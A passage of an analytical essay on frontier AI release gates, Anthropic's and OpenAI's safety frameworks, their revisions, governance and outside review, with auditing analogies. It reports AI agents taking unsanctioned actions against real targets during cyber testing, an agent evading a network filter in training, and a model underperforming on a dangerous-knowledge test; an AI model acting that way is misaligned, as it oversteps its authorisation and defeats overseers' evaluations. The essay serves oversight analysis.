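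A fixed limit can also reward a model for hiding its abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on the test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. If a law had required a score below 75 percent, Astra would have passed only because it underperformed.

Sometimes nobody knows where a test's threshold should be. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set provisional thresholds for three new biology tests that bear on the Critical level, and wrote that setting them was difficult. In one test, a model has to predict how well certain bat viruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra's best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. The gap is reassuring, but it depends on a threshold that OpenAI expects to revise.

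These are strong reasons not to write a particular test score into a statute, but weaker reasons for a company to publish no thresholds of its own. OpenAI's biology tests are a workable compromise, in which the company states a threshold, reports the score, explains problems with the test and then makes a judgement. It could do the same for safeguards by stating, before testing, what rate of successful attacks or how large a decline in monitoring would delay a release. It could still depart from the threshold if a test was faulty, but it would have to explain why, and outsiders could see whether its explanations always favoured a launch.

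### Harm before the public release

Some of the worst events of summer 2026 happened while companies and governments were gathering evidence. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI test. According to OpenAI, Astra played no part in the attack, and the safeguards then in use on its public products, which the test lacked, would probably have prevented it. OpenAI's framework makes safeguards during development a general requirement only for models rated Critical, and the company had not given any model that rating at the time.

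Britain's AISI also had an incident when it ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events AISI identified. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* adds that a private cybersecurity tester reported similar behaviour.

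AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. The access let them download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. AISI had also switched off filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do without them. The instructions named the simulated networks the agents were supposed to attack. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not surprised that agents set up this way had gone after real targets.

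Neither company sold its model in the form AISI tested, so conditions on public release could not have prevented the incident. Stricter evidence requirements could make such incidents more common, because a realistic test of dangerous abilities needs a model with few safeguards and a setting that resembles the real world. The EU's Code, for example, may require a company to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. Conditions on testing are therefore as important as conditions on release. OpenAI has promised to recommend security controls to outside testers of its models, and on 1 October AISI described changes to its own testing environment.

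OpenAI also now requires Astra-based models to pass tests of their behaviour before employees can use them, and then restricts access for a period. But running those tests means running the model before anyone knows how it will behave, so the first test has to be secure enough to contain a model that fails it.

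## Whether developers keep to gates they can rewrite

Careful tests protect nobody if a company relaxes its conditions as soon as a model fails them. Critics of company-set gates expect this to happen, and their argument has three premises:

1. A company loses money and falls behind competitors when it holds a model back.
2. The company can amend its own conditions for release.
3. Breaking or amending the conditions costs the company less than keeping to them.

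If all three conditions are true, the gate will fail when it matters most. Critics often state only the first two, but a company may keep a promise that hurts its business if breaking it would do more harm.

### What a company loses by waiting

The first premise is mostly right. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei called a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also has to answer to new shareholders, having raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Legal experts told NPR that the commercial demands on a public company may cloud decisions that could hurt its share price, such as delaying a risky model (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

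But a company can also lose by going ahead too early, as OpenAI did when the attack on Hugging Face led to a subpoena and contributed to its legal trouble in California. A reputation for caution can also bring commercial benefits. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in the practice once candidates told them this.

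These incentives work best against harms the company would have to pay for. They work less well against the rare, very large harms that company gates are meant for, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a release would earn $500 million but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the public would be better off without the release. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, and the release still looks profitable to its shareholders.

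### Eight revisions in three years

The second premise is true of every voluntary framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. The company has revised the policy eight times since 2023:

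| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model is far from a threshold; allowed more time between tests; added a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring the security standard then planned for dangerous models to cover sophisticated insiders |
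| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; added Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Reworded the research threshold; confirmed that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
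| 3.4, July 2026 | Reworded the research threshold again; guaranteed the unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, and Anthropic gave reasons for the others. For example, it excluded sophisticated insiders because it thought large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards posed a greater biological danger than the few employees who might be able to steal the model.

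Even so, Anthropic has tended to change rules it found hard to keep. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy during the first year, and it responded to three of them at least partly by changing the policy's text. Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk, which may well be right, but it also decided for itself whether the requirements it had missed were sensible.

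The largest change came in February 2026, with Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. It also changed protection against the most capable state hackers from a plan for Anthropic's future models to a recommendation for the whole industry.

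The old commitment had an exception, though few people seem to have noticed it. GovAI traces it to a clause in the 2023 policy for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI concludes that the promise to pause was always conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe it was binding.

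### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

Anthropic's main reason, which it still gives for not promising to pause alone, was that less careful developers would go ahead. They would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's other reason was that the old policy could discourage honest assessments of its models. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had a reason to conclude that the model had not.

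Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it on similar grounds. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He thought relying on specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious public goals would work better. GovAI reports that he also thought the highest security level on RAND's scale was not currently achievable and that sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

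GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first and then became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would make it fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they still thought the change made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and they feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

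In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, credits Anthropic with admitting beforehand that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them. He thinks the reversal makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future agreements.

Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's verdict both support much of the critics' case. If a strict gate gives a company a reason to misjudge its own models, the company is a poor judge of whether they have reached the gate. Softening the consequences of reaching the gate makes it easier for the company to answer honestly, but it also means that less depends on the answer.

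### Duties that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the general commitment with three narrower ones. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it still believes it has a significant lead |
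| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

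The first two commitments do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The first does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because the careless company cannot make a strong argument for safety. A single careless competitor could therefore release Anthropic from both duties to delay. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

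The Indian Express, in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Version 3.4 gives the company more freedom than that, because even when no competitor has released such a model, the first commitment requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that none will soon have one.

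OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also has a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

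This works more like Anthropic's old exception than its new commitments. OpenAI may lower its full requirements, whereas Anthropic starts from a more modest plan and may have to do more. OpenAI's conditions are useful because outsiders would at least learn about the change. But the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than a competitor is easy to meet if the competitor is careless. If OpenAI tolerated two successful attacks in 500 hours and a competitor's model allowed twenty, OpenAI could raise its limit to nineteen and still be more protective. Only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent that.

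### Redefining the research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much a company can change by redefining a term. In 2025 the policy had two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic would then have to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. The higher level applied to models that could dramatically accelerate AI development.

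On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework removed the lower level and the duty attached to it. The remaining threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

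In April, Anthropic added the distinction between faster progress and more productive researchers. In a November investigation by METR, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Under the April wording, even a gain that large does not meet the threshold unless capabilities also improve twice as fast.

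The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI doubles the pace of progress compared with what it would have been, but the observed pace stays the same. Suppose a measure of AI capability normally rises by 10 points a year, and then new ideas become harder to find. Progress would fall to 5 points a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because a steady trend might continue instead of speeding up.

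That is a sensible rule for detecting runaway progress, but it is less suitable for deciding when AI systems do so much of the research that people can no longer check it properly, which could happen even if progress is steady.

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Had it kept redefining the threshold to avoid reaching it, critics would have had an almost perfect example. METR had just estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, too wide a range to show whether the pace had doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

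Anthropic's statements to investors also became franker over those weeks. As Zinner shows, it first warned in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

The declaration supports Karnofsky's argument that companies will be more honest if honesty does them less harm. It did not require Anthropic to stop anything, so we can infer little from it about what the company would have declared if the old commitment to pause had still applied.

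### What the ratings can show

Public ratings could make developers more reluctant to weaken their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study that gave twelve frameworks a median score of 18 percent, backs each of its 780 judgements with reasons and quotations. A company that copied the best existing practices could score 54 percent overall and 75 percent on governance, where the median is 20 percent. Companies therefore make weak promises partly by choice, since a competitor has often already made a stronger one.

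SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. When a company publishes no list of changes, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic publishes one, so its retreats are easier to find than those of companies that disclose less.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June and organised under 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

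The institute found that all four of the leading companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold, so Anthropic could still come first overall a few months after dropping its best-known promise. Its C+ also reflects its testing, research and openness, which may be good reasons to rank it above the others, but the grade is not a forecast that the company will hold back a dangerous model.

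SaferAI's scores are similarly limited because they record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. They also involve subjective judgement, and Anthropic's score of 34 percent predates version 3.0. Testing whether a company keeps to its gate would require a record of the cases in which the gate should have stayed closed, and companies rarely publish enough to compile one.

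### What breaking the rules would cost

Large enough legal penalties could also make the third premise false. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. That is enough to pay the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 in about 26 minutes, and the EU's maximum fine in about 11 days.

Suppose the company's framework requires it to delay a new model for six weeks, and the model would have added 10 percent to its revenue in that time. The company would earn about $2.3 billion in those six weeks without the model, so the delay would cost it about $230 million.

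| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $600 million |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.005 percent | 3 percent |
| Gain from skipping the delay, if the company then pays one maximum penalty | $229 million | A loss of $370 million |
| Chance of the maximum penalty at which skipping the delay stops paying | None: it pays even if the penalty is certain | About 38 percent |

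California would have to prove about 230 separate violations to cancel the gain, and SaferAI notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's fine could deter the company only if it thought a very large fine was fairly likely. The Commission has not yet imposed one under these rules, and it may choose a much smaller amount.

The example ignores customers who would buy the model six weeks later, so waiting may cost less than $230 million. It also leaves out that the Commission can withdraw a model from the market, which might hurt the developer more than the fine, and that a lawsuit over actual harm could cost far more than SB 53's penalty.

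In California, the company can also avoid the penalty by properly amending its framework before the release, because it then breaks no promise. In the EU, officials could reject the new version as inadequate under Article 55. A larger fine in California would therefore do little by itself, because it would punish only companies that broke their frameworks without amending them first.

### Pauses that nobody ordered

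OpenAI stopped work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, although no court or regulator had ordered it to. The critics' argument implies that it would have continued.

Axios reported in August that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of software tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

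On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This decision is good evidence that companies do not always release a model when they have a product to sell. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. Its agents had attacked another company, state attorneys general were demanding answers, and another accident would have been very expensive. The decision shows that a developer may hold back a model after a public failure, but it is weaker evidence of what a developer will do with a dangerous model that has not yet caused one.

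Anthropic's delay in November is more informative on that point, because Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it. Mathur reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January, though smaller research projects will continue. The company is also testing a 14-day wait before using a more capable new model to improve its AI.

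Anthropic did all this nine months after it stopped promising to pause, but critics can answer that without that promise it is free to act differently next time. Mowshowitz is sceptical of Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes, but not always, gives something up in the short term to do the right thing.

The pauses also provide little evidence about how effective written gates are, because neither company's framework specified when it had to pause. In both cases managers decided to pause after assessing the situation, and outsiders who had read both frameworks carefully could not have predicted either decision.

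Amodei (2026) does not think the public should have to rely on such decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He now wants regulators to be able to block training, internal use and commercial release when the risk is unacceptable. He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve its successors.

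## Who owns the decision, and whether an outside checker can be independent

Until regulators have the powers Amodei wants, a few people inside each company decide whether to hold a model back. How well they can resist commercial pressure depends partly on who writes up the evidence, who can refuse a release, and who can overrule them.

### Who can say no

At Anthropic, staff with expertise in each kind of risk write the Risk Report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide, under Anthropic's policy, whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it goes ahead.

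The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. Both bodies must approve the Risk Report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, for example if the executives argued that Model X was dangerous but added little to the danger from a rival's chatbot. The executives would not need either body's approval if they argued instead that three successful attacks in 500 hours left little risk, so the requirement does not guard against an overly optimistic reading of the test results.

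When Anthropic created the Trust, it chose trustees with no financial stake in the company and gave them the power to appoint a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The Trust can therefore influence the company over several years, but it has no vote on a particular release except in the marginal-risk case.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives reports that colleagues have broken it, jobs that other organisations might separate. Anthropic limits the risk of combining them by letting staff report anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer. A complaint about the officer must also reach a board member, and the board gets quarterly updates on all complaints. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might break the policy.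 But the officer is still an employee, and the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

At OpenAI, leadership can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That is a broader power than Anthropic's policy gives the Trust. But a release at OpenAI can go ahead unless the committee delays it, whereas under Anthropic's marginal-risk rule the executives cannot proceed until both bodies agree.

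At Google DeepMind, the decision belongs to the governance body that reviews the safety case. The February 2025 version of its framework gave three examples of such bodies, all internal: DeepMind's councils on AGI safety and on responsibility, and a Google council on trust and safety compliance.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the evidence? | Staff experts | Staff, with some outside tests | Staff, in a safety case |
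| Who can say no? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk is a major argument | Leadership, after the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule them? | The board | The board, advised by its safety committee | Senior management and Alphabet's board, through their ordinary authority over the company |

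In all three companies, the people who write most of the evidence depend on the company for their jobs. A director with full power to stop Model X would not know to use that power if nobody had told her that the eighty volunteers were poor at questioning the model.

### A separate line to the board

Large companies in other industries deal with this problem through internal audit. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to the board, so the managers they check can't edit the findings first. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for AI companies. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, the board would approve it, and the auditors would have wide access to internal information.

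For Model X, the auditors could check three things:

- **The model.** They could ask whether the biology trial reflected what the model can really do, and whether the filters hold up against skilled attackers.
- **The systems around it.** They could test whether monitoring notices misuse and whether staff can copy the weights without permission.
- **The decision.** They could find out whether the executives saw the trial results before approving the release, and whether anyone overrode an objection.

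Gomez and colleagues think audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger but also cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of the decision process are cheaper, and their findings last longer because companies rarely change who has authority over what. But a company that pays only for a process audit might confirm that the right people followed the right procedure without finding out that they relied on a bad test.

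Audits are also hard to time around releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company audited once a year would release about three models between audits. Gomez and colleagues therefore consider quarterly audits, quick reviews of urgent questions and continuous checks of data such as access logs.

Companies can employ their own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists. Employees can see secret material with less risk of a leak, but outsiders may find it easier to criticise the company. The combined arrangement lets the company keep the most sensitive files for its own auditors while the outside specialists examine the rest.

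An internal auditor still works for the board, not the public. If the directors also want the launch, the auditor may have nobody else to persuade. SaferAI's scores showed that many AI companies have not promised to have an internal auditor, though the EU's Code normally expects signatories to have one. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but the policy does not require the reviewers to report to the board.

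Alongside its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic released a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and another by METR. The pilot report largely agrees with both reviews but does not accept every concern they raised. Anthropic published it before the differences were settled because it considered the subject urgent.

The contents of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also list a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the sabotage assessment. Claude might find mistakes that people missed, but it can't be an independent reviewer because the assessment is partly about whether Claude models would secretly undermine this kind of work.

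### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Anthropic's policy requires an external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, one past the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out that much. The employees who see the full report can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

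The Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, though Anthropic may keep that review private. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The narrower rule seems to apply, although a table in the policy suggests a broader duty. Among Anthropic's plans for models past the research threshold, the table lists Risk Reports "subject to external review", with no mention of redactions. But according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

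The capability condition gives Anthropic a good deal of control, because the company decides whether its models have crossed the threshold. Despite METR's doubts about the mid-July models, Anthropic had not concluded that they crossed it, so no review of the August report was compulsory. The declaration of 10 November could make a review compulsory for the next report, due by February 2027, if that report covers a model that Anthropic counts as highly capable.

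Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve its choice. The main rules are:

- Reviewers need significant experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, including knowledge of how such tests can mislead.
- They should have reasons to be candid. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies.
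- The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither may the people doing the review or anyone above them in the organisation.
- Those people also may not have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic, or share a home with an employee.

These rules leave gaps. An organisation that earned 90 percent of its income from AI developers would not depend on them "entirely". The rules also do not stop a reviewer from taking a job at Anthropic the week after finishing the review.

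Reviewers get more access than most outside testers do. At least one reviewer must see each section of the Risk Report, and Anthropic may remove only what it legally has to, not material that is merely sensitive. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree with it, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified and whether any affect their disagreements with the company.

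The reviewers publish their findings. They are not allowed to reveal confidential information such as a model's design, size or cost, but they can criticise both the Risk Report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

The main weakness is that the reviewers see the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers of Model X could therefore publish 37 days after the board received the report, and customers might have been using the model throughout. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but it has not promised to change a decision in response to a review.

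About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find, for example, that Anthropic published a Risk Report late or failed to brief the Trust. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result, and the detailed conflict-of-interest rules apply only to reviewers of Risk Reports.

### What METR has disagreed with

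METR has done most of the published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it disagreed most sharply with the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded in May that the evidence was inadequate to show this.

Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it, a possibility missing from the report's argument.

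METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. By then the model had been on sale for about three months.

METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in two other reviews. One (METR, 2025) examined the pilot report, in which Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible. The other, from November 2026, covered the July models. These reviews are evidence that METR will criticise a weak argument in public. In none of them did METR conclude that Anthropic should not have released a model, so they don't show what would happen if it did.

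METR's access has varied. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and an internal critique for its March review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original report and of a revised version it received three weeks later.

Its right to publish has varied too. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model without payment and drafted a summary. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

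Anthropic used its rights far more heavily in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

| Subject and date | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Ten working days of access to the model, among other evidence | Edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
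| Misalignment, 20 October | The internal Risk Report only | Veto or redact; it did neither |
| Speed of AI research, 5 November | Scores of unreleased models, internal estimates and staff interviews | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He also said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions.

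Both of McCandlish's reasons may be sincere, but the same redaction can protect both the public and Anthropic's profits, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. According to thezvi, the redacted material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow AI progress. That analysis bears directly on how fast the risk will grow, and readers could not check it. METR did secure the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, which readers might not otherwise have known, and to say whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

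The access still produced information that outsiders could not have found. thezvi reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. But METR needs Anthropic's consent to get such data again, so even a reviewer that takes no fee can have a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

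The best experimental evidence on whether such incentives distort an audit comes from Gujarat, in western India, where heavily polluting plants had to send the environmental regulator a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

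They studied 473 plants for two years. A random 233 of them entered the new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had several parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a favourable report.
3. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
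4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard.

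The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much emissions varied between plants), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement in reporting did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each would have achieved alone.

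The comparison with AI holds for the auditor's incentives. Under the Illinois law, a developer chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may hope to be hired again the next year. The Trust's power to approve Anthropic's reviewers gives some protection, but Anthropic still proposes them. A system closer to Gujarat's new one would have a public agency assign an auditor to the developer of Model X, pay the auditor from a fund that all large developers contribute to, and send another team to repeat some of the tests.

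The comparison with Gujarat fails on criteria because Gujarat had a numerical limit, and two competent people measuring the same chimney under the same conditions should get similar results. If a new team attacked Model X for 500 hours and succeeded seven times instead of three, the first team might have been less skilled rather than dishonest. Even if both teams succeeded three times, no legal limit would determine whether three was too many. Back-checks of an AI audit could still expose invented results, missing transcripts or tests that never took place.

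Random assignment also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had enough qualified firms for it to separate a plant from its usual auditor. If only two or three organisations can assess a frontier model, they will keep auditing the same few developers however the agency assigns them. Random assignment could also send software experts to judge the biology trial. An agency would first need a larger list of auditors, sorted by speciality.

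### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The United States has long let aircraft manufacturers do some of the government's certification work. For the Boeing 737 MAX, certain Boeing employees checked the company's designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing paid and managed them. The FAA therefore didn't need to hire enough engineers to check every part itself, and the people checking knew the aircraft well.

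Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a new flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the system in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

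The committee also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived possible undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and forbids manufacturers to interfere with their work.

AI regulators depend on company staff in much the same way. If a biologist at the developer of Model X knew that the volunteers had been badly chosen and kept quiet, officials reading the Model Report would probably miss the problem. AI regulators also face a similar shortage of experts. The FAA delegated much of the work despite decades of experience, so a new AI office is likely to rely on developers even more.

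Given good information, the FAA could apply detailed technical requirements and refuse to certify an aircraft. AI regulators have no comparable requirements or power. Boeing's failure also suggests that numerical limits may not be enough to solve the problem. Aviation had such limits, but the calculation for the 737 MAX relied on Boeing's poor assumption about pilots, and Boeing wanted the aircraft certified.

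### Auditor independence after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company, and it could have lost both by auditing Enron honestly.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. For companies listed in the United States, the act:

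- bans audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit;
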